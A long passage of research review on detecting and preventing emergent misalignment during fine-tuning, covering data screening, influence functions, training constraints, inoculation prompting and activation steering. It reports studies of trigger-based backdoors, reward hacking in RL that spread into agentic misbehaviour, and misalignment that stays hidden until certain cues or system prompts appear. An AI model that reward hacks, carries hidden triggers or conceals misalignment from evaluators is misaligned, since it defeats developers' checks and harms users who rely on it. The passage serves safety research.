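The bad pairs got into the dataset unintentionally. Its creators sampled responses from 20 language models and asked GPT-4o to grade them, and in some pairs GPT-4o gave the top grade to a response that complied with a harmful request. Xiao and Aranguri needed a trained model whose responses had already changed to trace the problem, so their method helps a developer repair the data for the next run. Bhalla and colleagues' pipeline can warn a developer before the first run.

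### Screening data for a chosen trait

A developer who already has a trait in mind can use a simpler test. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits such as sycophancy. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the process starts from a plain-language description of the trait. The researcher prompts the model to produce one set of responses with the trait and another without it, and the persona vector is the difference between the two sets' average activations. The researcher computes a vector at each of several layers and keeps the one that has the strongest effect when used to steer the model.

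To screen a training example, Chen and colleagues compare its response with the one the model would give anyway:

projection difference = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here v is the persona vector, x the prompt, y the training response, y′ the model's own response, and a the activations. Suppose a flattering training response projects onto the sycophancy vector at 3.0, and the model's own response to that prompt projects at 2.8. The difference is 0.2, so training on this example should change the model little. Suppose another training response projects at 1.5, and the model's own response projects at 0.2. This training response looks less sycophantic than the first, but the difference is 1.3, so training on it should do more to make the model sycophantic. Xiao and Aranguri note that Chen and colleagues found strong correlations between how training data projected onto persona vectors and how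 fine-tuning changed the model's behaviour.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, tested this method and a faster version, the vector filter, which skips the model's own response and uses only v · a(x, y). They built four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and school maths solutions with mistakes. They ranked the examples by how much each should make a model "evil", removed either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked ones, and retrained.

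Both versions worked well on the opinions and the medical advice. On the maths mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful half. Training on many wrong sums can make a model more malicious, but there is little in their text for an "evil" vector to detect. This makes such data important for preventing emergent misalignment. Projection difference could still work well on the maths mistakes, but it was less reliable than influence-based methods, which estimate an example's effect from gradients.

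The vector filter did much better on OASST1, a dataset of human-written conversations, some of them toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100, and its score on a test of conversational ability from 38 to 67. When Kowal and colleagues kept only the 5% of the data that the vector filter rated safest, ability still reached 67 and the evil score was 0.8. No other method achieved a better combination. The filter presumably did better here because toxic conversations resemble the trait far more than maths errors do.

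Similar screening can select lessons a developer wants. In *From Insight to Action*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for SAE features that are active on most examples of a task, and kept those that improved performance when amplified. They then fine-tuned on the examples that activated these features most. Gemma-2-2B solved 37.8% of a set of maths problems after training on half the data, compared with 32.2% after training on all of it. Two larger models gained less than one percentage point over full training.

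### Influence functions

Projection methods examine only the training text and the model's response to the same prompt. Influence functions estimate what an example does to the model's behaviour elsewhere. They approximate a counterfactual: how would the model change if the developer gave one training example slightly more weight? The estimate is

influence of z on φ = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where ∇L(z) is the loss gradient on example z, and φ is a measure of the behaviour, such as the loss on a particular test response. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Multiplying by its inverse gives more weight to directions in which the loss curves gently, because the rest of the training data resists movement in those directions least.

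H has a row and a column for every parameter, so it is too large to invert exactly for a large language model. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used an approximation to scale the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They used it to study behaviors including role-playing and the transfer of knowledge between languages. They also found a surprising limitation, which was that influence fell to almost zero when they reversed the order of key phrases.

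A year later, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, reported poor results in most of the settings they tried. They blamed errors in approximating the inverse and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged. More fundamentally, they objected that influence functions estimate changes in parameters, which do not always alter behaviour.

Influence functions also tend to pick up the wording of the test response. Kowal and colleagues examined a model's answer to a question about revenge. The answer urged violence but also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. Influence functions ranked legal terms, tax relief and restaurant meals among the top concepts in the training data. Kowal and colleagues' alternative, Concept Influence, replaces the gradient of the loss on the test response with the gradient of the activation along a concept's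 direction, in this case "evil". With this method, the top concepts included conspiracy theories, criminality and historical oppression.

In the retraining experiments, Concept Influence outperformed ordinary influence functions on all four datasets, including the one with maths mistakes. The rankings also showed that the harm was spread unevenly across the training examples. Training on the full insecure-code mixture gave an evil score of about 1, while training on only the most influential examples gave scores about ten times higher.

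| Method | What it compares | Model it needs | Seconds per 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | Training response with trait direction | Before fine-tuning | 57 |
| Projection difference | The same, minus the model's own response | Before fine-tuning | 142 |
| Influence functions | Training gradient with gradient on a test response | After fine-tuning | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | Training gradient with gradient of a concept | After fine-tuning | 1,170 |

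The times for the last two methods exclude the time needed to approximate H⁻¹. Kowal and colleagues also computed both from the fine-tuned model, which is a bigger obstacle for intentional design. The most reliable methods on the maths mistakes therefore needed a finished run, and only less reliable ones could have given a warning beforehand.

The mathematics helps explain the difference. Replacing H with the identity matrix turns Concept Influence into the inner product of two gradients, the usual first-order estimate of how training on one text changes the model's behavior on another. Kowal and colleagues show that this product contains a matrix M, which describes how a push on the training text's activations moves the test text's activations through their shared parameters. Replacing M with the identity as well leaves v · ∇L, where the gradient is now with respect to the activations. Apart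 from its sign and the weighting by activation, this is the quantity that Goodfire averages over tokens. Replacing the gradient with a difference in activations then gives projection difference.

The methods that use less compute therefore leave out M, which describes how a lesson spreads from one text to another. Using them requires assuming that whatever an example teaches on its own text carries over unchanged to every other text. That may be reasonable for toxic conversations, but emergent misalignment depends on how the lesson spreads.

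Developers may be able to rank training examples by their influence without learning what the examples teach. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used influence scores to select data that made models more or less misaligned. The scores correlated somewhat with how wrong and how assertive the advice was, but selecting data by those two properties worked less well than selecting it by score. The most influential examples also differed between models. A developer could use such scores to remove harmful examples, but would still lack the named lesson that McGrath's chooser needs.

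Other recent work suggests that the scores themselves should be treated with caution. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that a training example can score highly because it shares a different property with the test case, one that is only correlated with the property of interest. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of filtering or reweighting the data. Retraining is still the most convincing check, but repeating it for every example would take far too much compute.

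### Which signal suits which job

Activations show which concepts are present as a model processes a text, while gradients show which change would make a given output more or less likely. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) compared the two on 15 tasks and ten language models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters.

They specified each concept with contrasting words in the same context, such as "she" and "he", and built directions from activations, gradients with respect to activations, and gradients with respect to parameters. They tested how well each direction detected the concept, and how much adding or subtracting the direction changed the probability of the relevant word. To rule out changes that simply damaged the model, they allowed only interventions that kept at least 99% of its general language-modelling score.

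Averaged activations worked best for detection, and averaged parameter gradients worked best for changing behaviour. Gradients with respect to activations changed behaviour about twice as much as activations did, provided the researchers chose a suitable layer. SAE features had the smallest average effect on behaviour.

For a developer, this suggests using activations to find the examples that contain an unwanted concept, and gradients to decide how to change the model. It also suggests treating Goodfire's list with some care. The list is based on gradients along SAE directions, and an SAE feature can activate on pirate speech without covering all the directions through which the model produces it. An update could then teach more pirate speech than the pirate features' scores suggest.

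However, Drechsel and Herbold measured only the next word. They also steered or edited models instead of training them on new data, so their experiments do not settle which signal better predicts what a dataset will teach. Kowal and colleagues' retraining results are more direct evidence, and in those results the better signal depended on how closely the training text resembled the behaviour it caused.

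### Why reinforcement learning is harder to read

With a fixed dataset, a developer can examine every example before the first update. In RL, only the prompts and the grader exist in advance. The model writes the responses as it trains, so those at step 500 come from a model that 499 updates have changed. Goodfire argues in its essay that the developer would have to anticipate every interaction between the model and its environment, which is practically impossible at scale.

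Some of what RL teaches a model is still predictable from the reward, as in Bottman and Oblomkov's bluffing experiments, but they already knew which two strategies to compare.

Sampling the starting model would reveal its common strategies but miss many of the rare ones. Suppose a model cheats in one of every 10,000 attempts. A developer who reads 1,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of seeing no cheating. A training run with 100,000 attempts will almost certainly include some cheating, and if cheating earns more reward than the average attempt, GRPO will make it more common.

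The developer could instead read each batch after the model has written it but before the update. Gradient attribution would still apply if the calculation included the rewards. GRPO compares each response's reward with its group's average, so training can reinforce a response in one group and discourage the same response in another.

Long attempts make this kind of reading harder. If cheating takes up 20 tokens of a 10,000-token attempt, and a cheating feature scores 1 on each of those tokens and 0 elsewhere, its average score is only 0.002. The model also chooses each token by random sampling, and backpropagation cannot pass through that choice, so the gradient does not show how a different early decision would have changed the rest of the attempt.

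There is some evidence that RL's effects also take longer to settle. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of each of two Qwen models with SFT and another with RL, on identical data. They compared the copies using a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that describes several models with one shared set of features. SFT quickly added many specialised features, which stabilised early, while RL made smaller changes that continued to develop throughout the run. A reading taken near the start of RL would therefore probably go out of date sooner than one taken near the start of SFT, even if the features kept their meanings.

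Shi, Han and colleagues also found a small set of features that were more active in the RL-trained model on problems the original model had failed. Disabling these features made the RL-trained model worse, and amplifying them in the original model improved it, even on unfamiliar tasks. A developer might learn a lot by tracking such features during training, but the researchers could identify them only by comparing the original model with the trained one.

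## Limiting each update with other data

A developer can also limit an update by using a second dataset at each step to restrict how far, or in which direction, the first dataset moves the model. Unlike filtering by concept, this doesn't require the developer to find out which concepts the update contains or to name the unwanted lesson. But the second dataset has to resemble the situations in which that lesson would do harm.

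### Learning a task without losing alignment

*Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) considers a developer who has a task dataset and a small set of examples of aligned behaviour. The goal is a model that does well on new examples of the task (task performance), on related skills outside the task (capability generalisation), and on tests of its conduct outside the task (aligned generalisation). The researchers kept the alignment data to less than a quarter of the size of the training data and left many contexts uncovered, since a real developer could not cover them all.

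In one of their task datasets, users either ask for the greatest common divisor of some numbers or propose an answer and ask whether it is right. Every proposed answer is right, so the assistant always agrees. Training a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on this data improved its maths, including on a related operation that isn't in the dataset. The model also began to confirm users' false claims about maths, capital cities and medicine, even where it gave the correct answer when asked directly.

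In a second experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, which causes emergent misalignment. The goal was a model that gives bad medical advice but behaves well everywhere else. This stands in for any behaviour that is useful in one setting and dangerous in others.

One remedy is to mix alignment data into the training data. In the medical experiment, adding about 300 helpful and harmless chats slightly lowered general alignment. Giving those chats more weight improved alignment, but the model learned less of the task.

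A toy experiment suggests why mixing failed. The researchers taught a model to name a colour for each combination of a point and a trigger word, then retrained it with new colours for words about positive emotions. Its accuracy on every other category fell to zero. When they mixed one food word with its original colours into the retraining data, the model got that word right but still failed on other foods. With five words from a category, accuracy rose across that category and often beyond it. Words for negative emotions, which are close in meaning to the retrained ones, recovered most slowly.

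Azarbal and colleagues got better results by using the alignment data as a constraint. One version adds a penalty to the loss:

L = L_task + β × (average over alignment prompts x of KL[ p_new(· | x) ‖ p_old(· | x) ])

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a user claims that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The old model assigns a probability of 0.9 to beginning its reply with "No" and 0.1 to "Yes", while the new model assigns 0.5 to each. The divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51, so with β = 1 the drift toward agreeing adds 0.51 to the loss.

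Another version, gradient projection, changes the update directly. If g_T is the gradient on the task data and g_A the gradient on the alignment data, the training program uses

g = g_T − (g_T · g_A / |g_A|²) g_A

With g_T = (3, 1) and g_A = (0, 2), the result is (3, 0). To first order, a plain gradient step in this direction leaves the loss on the alignment batch unchanged, but it may still change behaviour that the batch doesn't cover.

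They also tried penalising changes in the model's activations on the alignment data, running DPO on pairs of aligned and misaligned responses, and using two techniques that restrict changes to small add-on matrices. Most of these methods have a setting like β. Training one model at each value and plotting task performance against alignment gives a trade-off curve.

In the medical experiment, the KL penalty and DPO had the best curves. In the maths experiment, gradient projection gave the best single result, but the results varied a lot across six training runs. No method removed the trade-off, though longer training with the KL penalty eased it.

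A penalty computed on the chats worked much better than training on the same chats, which is a little odd. One commenter on the post objected that if the old model had written the chats, the penalty would amount to adding more of them. The researchers replied that the chats came from elsewhere, so mixing them into the training data taught the model their particular patterns, whereas the penalty kept it close to its own earlier answers. Some of the chats were also poor examples, because they came from a preference dataset, where the preferred response only has to be better than the rejected one.

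### What the defences cost

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, measured how much such defences interfere with legitimate tasks. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. They also trained models on arithmetic with the meanings of the operators swapped and on reading-comprehension questions in Faroese, and used RL to train a smaller model on school maths.

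The first two columns below are averages over the four harmful datasets. A high number in the second column is good here, because it means the model still learned the narrow behaviour in its training data despite the defence. The other columns give accuracy on the legitimate tasks.

| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the trained domain | Swapped operators, hardest level | Faroese | School maths |
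|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 37.7% | 41.6% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 0% | 44.6% | 87.7% |
| Penalty on activation changes | 18.8% | 36.0% | 37.7% | 39.5% | not tested |
| Mixing in 5% random benign data | 2.2% | 35.5% | 38.2% | 40.9% | 91.3% |
| Mixing in 5% selected benign data | 1.0% | 36.3% | 38.5% | 40.3% | not tested |

These figures come from single runs, except for the school maths results, which average three, so the small differences mean little. The zero for the KL penalty is a large difference, though. Kaczér and colleagues computed the penalty on the task data itself, so it opposed exactly the change that the swapped operators required. Azarbal and colleagues computed theirs on separate alignment data, which should interfere less with an unusual task. Even the stricter penalty did no harm on Faroese. Its protection may not last, however. Kaczér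 and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues in which misalignment spread again after a little training without the penalty.

Random mixing worked much better here than in the medical experiment with Qwen3-8B, although both added roughly 270 examples. Kaczér and colleagues drew theirs from a broad collection of instructions, and Azarbal and colleagues also got better results when they switched to more diverse safety data. The two studies also used different cutoffs for misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment, while Azarbal and colleagues used a cutoff of 80, so a mildly bad answer would count as misaligned only in the latter study.

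Kaczér and colleagues also tried mixing in responses that the original model had written. The trained model then gave misaligned answers 1.9% of the time, compared with 2.2% when they used the dataset's own responses, and it was less incoherent. At least in their setting, who wrote the responses had little effect on alignment.

The best defence in the table chooses which benign examples to add. For each candidate, the researchers compare the loss under the original model with the average loss under several models that they have deliberately misaligned:

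score = (misaligned loss − aligned loss) / (aligned loss + ε)

where ε is a small constant that keeps very low losses from dominating. An example with losses of 1.5 and 1.0 scores about 0.5. A high score means that a misaligned model would find the response unlikely, so training on it should push against misalignment. Many of the top examples were refusals, which made the trained model's answers less coherent, so the researchers filtered those out.

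This method requires misaligned models to compare against, so a developer has to know roughly what kind of misalignment to expect. The comparison models don't have to match it exactly. Those used for the insecure-code run were trained on bad legal, medical and security advice. A different problem, such as sycophancy, would probably need its own comparison models.

### Following a small dataset where a larger one allows it

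Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Post-Training*, use a large dataset to limit a small one. Their developer has a few examples of the desired task, the target data, and a large pool of general data that only partly matches it. Training on the target data alone risks overfitting, which means learning accidental details of a few examples. Training on the pool is more stable but aims at a somewhat different goal. So they take the direction of each update from the target data and allow only updates that the general data supports:

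new θ = θ − η u, where u is the member of U closest to g*

Here g* is the average gradient on a batch of target data. U is the set of permitted updates, which the training program builds only from the gradients of a batch of general data.

Suppose a model has two parameters and g* is (4, 2). Three general examples have the gradients (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, −2).

| Permitted updates | Chosen update u |
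|---|---|
| The average of all three general gradients | (2, 0.67) |
| The average of any two | (2, 2) |
| The average of any two, with a separate choice for each parameter | (3, 2) |
| Any update at all | (4, 2) |

In the second row, the possible averages are (2, 2), (3, −1) and (1, 1). Their squared distances from (4, 2) are 4, 10 and 10, so the program picks (2, 2). With a step size of 0.1, it moves the parameters from (1, 1) to (0.8, 0.8). The third row uses the first and third examples to update the first parameter, and the first and second examples to update the second parameter. The first row is ordinary training on the general data, and the last is training on the target data alone.

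For a real model, there are far too many possible subsets of the general examples to compare, so Hu and colleagues rank the examples by the inner product of their gradients with g* and keep the top ones. In their preferred version, they select examples separately for each layer. When they used one selection for all layers, a single layer dominated it, with scores 22 to 38 times larger than those of the type of layer with the next-largest scores in the same block.

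The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on several question-answering tasks, with 16 target examples for each. On one task, where the answers are passages from a supplied text, ordinary training on the general pool scored 4.9, choosing one set of examples for all layers scored 13.7, choosing a separate set for each layer scored 48.3, and training on the target data alone scored 51.1. On another task, where the model has to know the answer already, the same four methods scored 12.7, 13.5, 14.0 and 9.3. Sixteen examples can teach a model how to format its answers but cannot teach it many facts. The gains also shrank when the general pool already resembled the target.

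The method also helped in RL. A model trained to avoid toxic language ended up about a tenth as toxic as one given standard training, and a maths model reached higher accuracy than one trained with standard GRPO. Compared with standard training, each step took up to 20% longer on small models and slightly less time on a three-billion-parameter model.

Hu and colleagues designed the method to prevent overfitting and did not test it against emergent misalignment, so its usefulness for alignment is an inference. A developer could treat a narrow, risky dataset as the target data and ordinary well-behaved conversations as the general data. If no combination of those conversations pushes the model toward malice, the projection should block most of the change toward malice that the risky dataset would cause.

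The theory behind the method only partly supports this idea, because it models the problem as random noise. If v is the total variance of the gradient across target examples and m is the number in a batch, the expected squared error from following the target data alone is v/m. With enough target data, this error vanishes and there is no reason to limit the update. But a bad lesson that runs through the whole dataset, as in the insecure code, is not noise. More examples would only make it clearer, and any failure to follow it would count as an error under the theory.

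### Broadening the data instead

A simpler approach is to change the training data until the intended lesson is the easiest to learn. In the divisor dataset, a developer could add users who propose wrong answers and an assistant who corrects them. A model that always agreed would then have a higher loss. Azarbal and colleagues found that corrections about divisors reduced sycophancy on divisor questions, but corrections about more distant subjects did not. They also point out that anyone who read this dataset could have spotted the flaw. A developer may not know what data to add when the flaw is subtler.

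Broader data can also teach the model to behave badly only in certain contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for poisoned fish dishes and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions for emergent misalignment. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

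The researchers then mixed insecure code with helpful chats. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the data, GPT-4o gave fewer than 0.4% misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the questions also asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25%, and it was still 22.3% when only a fifth of the data was insecure code. A model trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful chats also became misaligned when the prompt contained coding cues.

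A model can fit such a mixture by behaving badly around code and well in chats, and training on the added chats doesn't correct the bad behavior. Adding harmless answers in the Python format might stop that format from triggering it, but the developer would first have to suspect that the format was a trigger. On some questions, misalignment under the coding instruction was highest with an intermediate mixture, so replacing some of the insecure code with chats could make it worse.

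Dubiński and colleagues still consider mixing useful, because it lowered the rate of misaligned answers even when the cues were present. But their results make it harder to judge whether the other defences worked. Azarbal and colleagues measured general alignment mainly with questions from the original work on emergent misalignment, as did Kaczér and colleagues. A good score on those questions could mean either that a defence removed the misalignment or that it left the misalignment tied to a cue.

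A model's earlier training also affects which lesson is easiest for it to learn. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed this with the cheese preferences. A developer who finds a data mixture that works for one model would therefore have to test it again on the next.

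## Changing prompts and activations during training

According to Goodfire, deleting an unwanted concept's direction from the gradient eventually fails because the model learns another way to express the concept. Other methods change the prompts or activations used during training. Some of these reduce the incentive to learn the concept, while others block only one way of learning it.

### Deleting a concept from the gradient

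If g is the gradient with respect to the activations and d is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1, the training program replaces g with

g − (g · d) d

The update then no longer pushes the activations along d.

A toy model with two activations shows how training can get around this. Suppose the strength of its pirate speech is s = 2a₁ + 0.5a₂, where a₁ is the pirate feature the developer has found and a₂ is another activation that makes pirate words slightly more likely. Both start at 0, and the loss is ½(s − 4)², so the model fits the data best when s is 4. Ordinary training reaches that point mostly by raising a₁. If the developer deletes the a₁ direction from the gradient, a₁ stays at 0, but a₂ rises to 8, and the model talks like a pirate as much as it would have after ordinary training.

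Deletion does slow the learning. In the toy model, s at first rises 17 times more slowly than in ordinary training, so a short run could end before the second route has much effect. This may be why Goodfire says only that the method will "eventually" fail.

There is little evidence for the claim, and Goodfire's essay doesn't report an experiment that tests it. It does fit Drechsel and Herbold's finding that SAE features changed behaviour less on average than other directions did, since a feature may cover only some of the routes to a concept. Azarbal and colleagues' gradient projection did well in one experiment, but they recalculated the direction from alignment data during training, whereas Goodfire's claim is about a direction fixed in advance.

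### Asking for the unwanted trait

Inoculation prompting keeps the training responses but adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait. The developer removes that instruction after training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed the method independently and published it in October 2025, in papers both titled *Inoculation Prompting*.

Tan and colleagues first tried the method on two harmless traits. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on correct solutions to school maths problems, all written in capitalised Spanish. After ordinary training, the model also answered unrelated requests in capitalised Spanish. When they added a statement to the training prompts that the model always speaks Spanish, the trained model answered in English, often still in capitals. When they instead wrote that it always uses capitals, it answered in Spanish with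 almost no capitals.

To see why, suppose the next word in a training response is Spanish, and the model gives it a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.9 with it. The gradient raises the word's score in proportion to 1 minus its probability, so adding the instruction reduces the push from 0.99 to 0.1. The model still has to learn capitals from the data because the instruction doesn't mention them.

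The researchers saw this pattern when they repeated the experiment on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and tracked it during training. With the Spanish instruction in place, the probability of capitalised English answers soon became high, while that of Spanish answers without capitals levelled off early.

Tan and colleagues then tested three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. One contained insecure code, another contained reward hacking, and the third contained only unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for recorder solos played out of tune. Training with the same prompt, which described the assistant as malicious, greatly reduced misalignment from all three. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data, such as writing insecure code, and showed it without the prompt. The researchers suggest that the prompt accounts for the malice the model infers from the data but not for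 the narrow behaviour.

The content of the prompt matters a great deal. A prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code prevented emergent misalignment, but a very similar prompt that didn't mention them did not. In another experiment, the researchers planted a backdoor, which is bad behaviour triggered by a hidden cue, by mixing 6,000 examples of secure code with 6,000 examples of insecure code whose prompts contained a special marker. A training prompt that said the assistant turns malicious when it sees an unusual token largely disabled the backdoor, even though it did not name the marker. Prompts that did not mention any trigger were much less effective.

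An instruction can also work through an association that the model has only just learned. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to speak Spanish when the prompt gave it a certain name. Putting that name in later training prompts worked about as well as asking for Spanish directly. A second name, which they had linked to writing in capital letters, had a weaker effect.

### How well it preserves the intended skill

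Wichers and colleagues tested whether a model could still learn something useful from flawed data. They fine-tuned models on four datasets that each taught a skill along with an unwanted behaviour.

| Training data | Unwanted behaviour | Result with inoculation prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Coding problems | Returning the one answer the visible test checks | With two of four prompts, Qwen 2 7B solved more problems than before training |
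| Restaurant reviews to rate | Giving higher ratings to reviews that mention ambiance | The best prompt recovered most of the accuracy that the false pattern had cost |
| Divisor problems with proposed answers | Agreeing with users who are wrong | Most prompts that said the user was right reduced this, usually with a small loss of skill |
| Persuasive replies on Reddit | Insulting the reader | Four of five prompts reduced toxicity, and the replies became slightly more persuasive |

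Every training solution in the coding experiment cheated, but the researchers suggest that the model still learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions. They also compared inoculation with a simpler method, which trains the model as usual and adds a safety instruction when people use it. Every inoculation prompt did better than the simpler method in the coding experiment.

The divisor problems come from the dataset that Azarbal and colleagues used to study sycophancy. Their results show that the developer has to describe the unwanted behavior precisely. Training with prompts that asked the model to praise the user made it praise users less, but it still agreed with their wrong answers. Changing one verb in a successful prompt made it far less effective.

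Wichers and colleagues propose choosing a prompt before training by trying several on the untrained model and picking the one that produces the most unwanted behaviour. Across the prompts they tested, the correlation between the amount of unwanted behaviour and the prompt's success was 0.57 for both sycophancy and coding with Mixtral (another open model), 0.69 for toxicity and 0.90 for the restaurant reviews. The method failed for Qwen 2 on the coding problems because that model had not yet learned to follow instructions, so none of the prompts made it cheat.

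They also offer a rough theory of how much of a trait training will add:

change in trait = k (D − P)

Here D is the level of the trait in the training data, and P is the level the untrained model shows when given the instruction. The constant k measures how much of a change learned with the instruction carries over to prompts without it. The equation assumes that training fits the data perfectly.

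Suppose the data show a trait at level 80 out of 100, and the model normally shows it at 10. With k = 1, ordinary training raises the trait by 70. If an instruction already raises it to 75, training adds only 5. The incentive to raise the trait disappears when the prompted level, P, reaches the level in the data, D. If P exceeds D, training should lower the trait.

The equation also applies to wanted traits. When researchers wanted GPT-4.1 mini to learn playfulness but not brevity, asking for brief answers during training worked very well. When they wanted empathy but not playfulness, asking for playful answers also stopped the model from learning empathy. Playful answers tend to be empathetic, so the instruction already elicited much of the empathy in the data.

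The method also requires a developer to know the unwanted behaviour beforehand, so it does not cover the unexpected behaviours that make emergent misalignment dangerous. Preliminary experiments in two of the settings suggested that the protection may weaken over longer training. Two of the six models became more likely to show the unwanted behaviour when a user asked for it. Using the prompts on clean data did not significantly harm the intended skills, though one model became worse at following instructions.

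### Changing the activations instead

Preventative steering uses the same idea without words. Chen and colleagues described it in their 2025 work on persona vectors. While the model processes a training example, the program adds the vector v for the unwanted trait to the activations h at a chosen layer:

h → h + αv

The number α scales the vector that the developer adds to the activations. The model computes its output from the altered activations, so it already expresses the trait, and the loss pushes its weights less toward expressing it. After training, the developer stops adding the vector.

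In the toy model, adding 2 to a₁ raises s to 4. The loss is already at its minimum, so training changes neither activation, and s returns to 0 when the steering stops. Steering therefore removes the incentive for every route, including routes the developer has not found. But the steering must have the right strength. Adding 1 supplies only half of the pirate speech, and training supplies the rest. Adding 3 makes s too high, so training pushes it down, and the finished model has s = −2.

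Wichers and colleagues treat steering and prompting as two ways of changing the context in which a model trains, so their equation covers both. They say prompting is simpler because the developer only edits text. Steering might work better for models like Qwen 2, which did not follow the inoculation instruction, because steering does not depend on the model understanding a request.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, does the opposite. Instead of adding the unwanted concept, it removes the concept from the activations while the model trains:

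h → h − (h · d) d

Ablation uses a formula similar to gradient deletion's, but it changes how the model computes its output. It removes the activations' component along d before later layers can use it, whereas gradient deletion leaves that component in place. The model therefore cannot lower its loss by strengthening the concept along d at that layer. The developer stops the ablation after training.

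| Method in the toy model | Final a₁ | Final a₂ | Pirate speech s after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.9 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Deleting the first direction from the gradient | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Removing the first direction from the activations | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Steering that adds 2 to a₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ablation blocks one route to the trait but does not remove the incentive to learn it. How much this matters probably depends on the data. A model trained on pirate text has to find another route to pirate speech, but a model can learn to write insecure code without becoming malicious. If the developer blocks malice, the easiest remaining way to fit the data might be to learn only the insecure code. So ablation seems better suited to emergent misalignment than to pirate speech, as long as the developer has found the right direction to ablate.

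### Reward hacking in reinforcement learning

Both inoculation papers used supervised fine-tuning. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported on the method in RL, in a setup based on Anthropic's production training. The models learned to reward hack, and this made them misaligned more generally. The tests included ordinary chat questions, agentic tasks (in which a model acts with tools), and realistic sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Dubiński and colleagues discuss the results in detail.

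MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the models standard safety training, using rewards based on human preferences. This removed the misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests, so a developer who checked only chat would have concluded that the problem was solved.

Changing the training prompt to make hacking acceptable worked better, reducing emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. The researchers used the same prompt when generating the model's attempts and when training on them, and they tested the model without it. They suggest that a model learns from its original training text to associate reward hacking with bad character, and that this association no longer applies when the prompt permits hacking.

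On this account, the prompt removes the reason for hacking to change the rest of the model's behaviour. The grader still rewards hacking, so a developer who wants a model that doesn't hack would still need a better grader or some other method.

The timing of the prompt change also seems to matter. In one variant, MacDiarmid and colleagues took attempts the model had already written, rewrote the prompts to permit hacking, and fine-tuned the model on the result. The misalignment still spread, especially on agentic tests. Anthropic has nevertheless started using inoculation prompting in training Claude, so it matters whether the method removes a trait or only hides it.

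### When the trait comes back

Wichers and colleagues' equation describes the model without the training prompt. But a model can also fit its training data by learning to show a trait only in certain contexts. Tan and colleagues had already noticed that some system prompts, including one that asked for good behaviour, brought misalignment back in their inoculated models.

Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing insecure code with helpful chats hid misalignment behind coding cues. They found that inoculation can hide it too. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions shared a formatting instruction, which they also used in their tests. Without inoculation, 11% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned. With one inoculation prompt, the rate fell to 2%, but it rose to as much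 as 13% under some system prompts.

Those figures are less damning because the models without inoculation also responded to system prompts, with misalignment rates from 3% to 19%. At their worst, the inoculated models were roughly as misaligned as the others were on average. A developer who saw only the 2% figure would still underestimate the risk.

The effect on the model's claimed identity was larger. Without inoculation, the model said it was Hitler in 31% of replies when asked its name. A different inoculation prompt usually reduced this to 1% or less, but the rate was close to 100% when the researchers used the training prompt again. Prompts with similar wording, even those that gave the opposite instruction, brought the identity back in some runs but not in others. One related prompt produced it in 90% of replies from some models and none from others, although the models differed only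 in random seed.

Models inoculated against the effects of insecure code behaved similarly. They gave misaligned answers at rates of up to 31%, depending on the system prompt, and some of the prompts that triggered these answers were benign. The same benign prompts did not cause misalignment in the original GPT-4.1 or in a copy trained on secure code.

Dubiński and colleagues also reexamined a finding from the first work on emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues had found that training on insecure code did not cause broad misalignment when the users in the training data asked for the code for teaching purposes. Dubiński and colleagues confirmed this for GPT-4.1 on the standard questions, but when the questions resembled the training prompts, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. The rate for GPT-4o was 0.3%.

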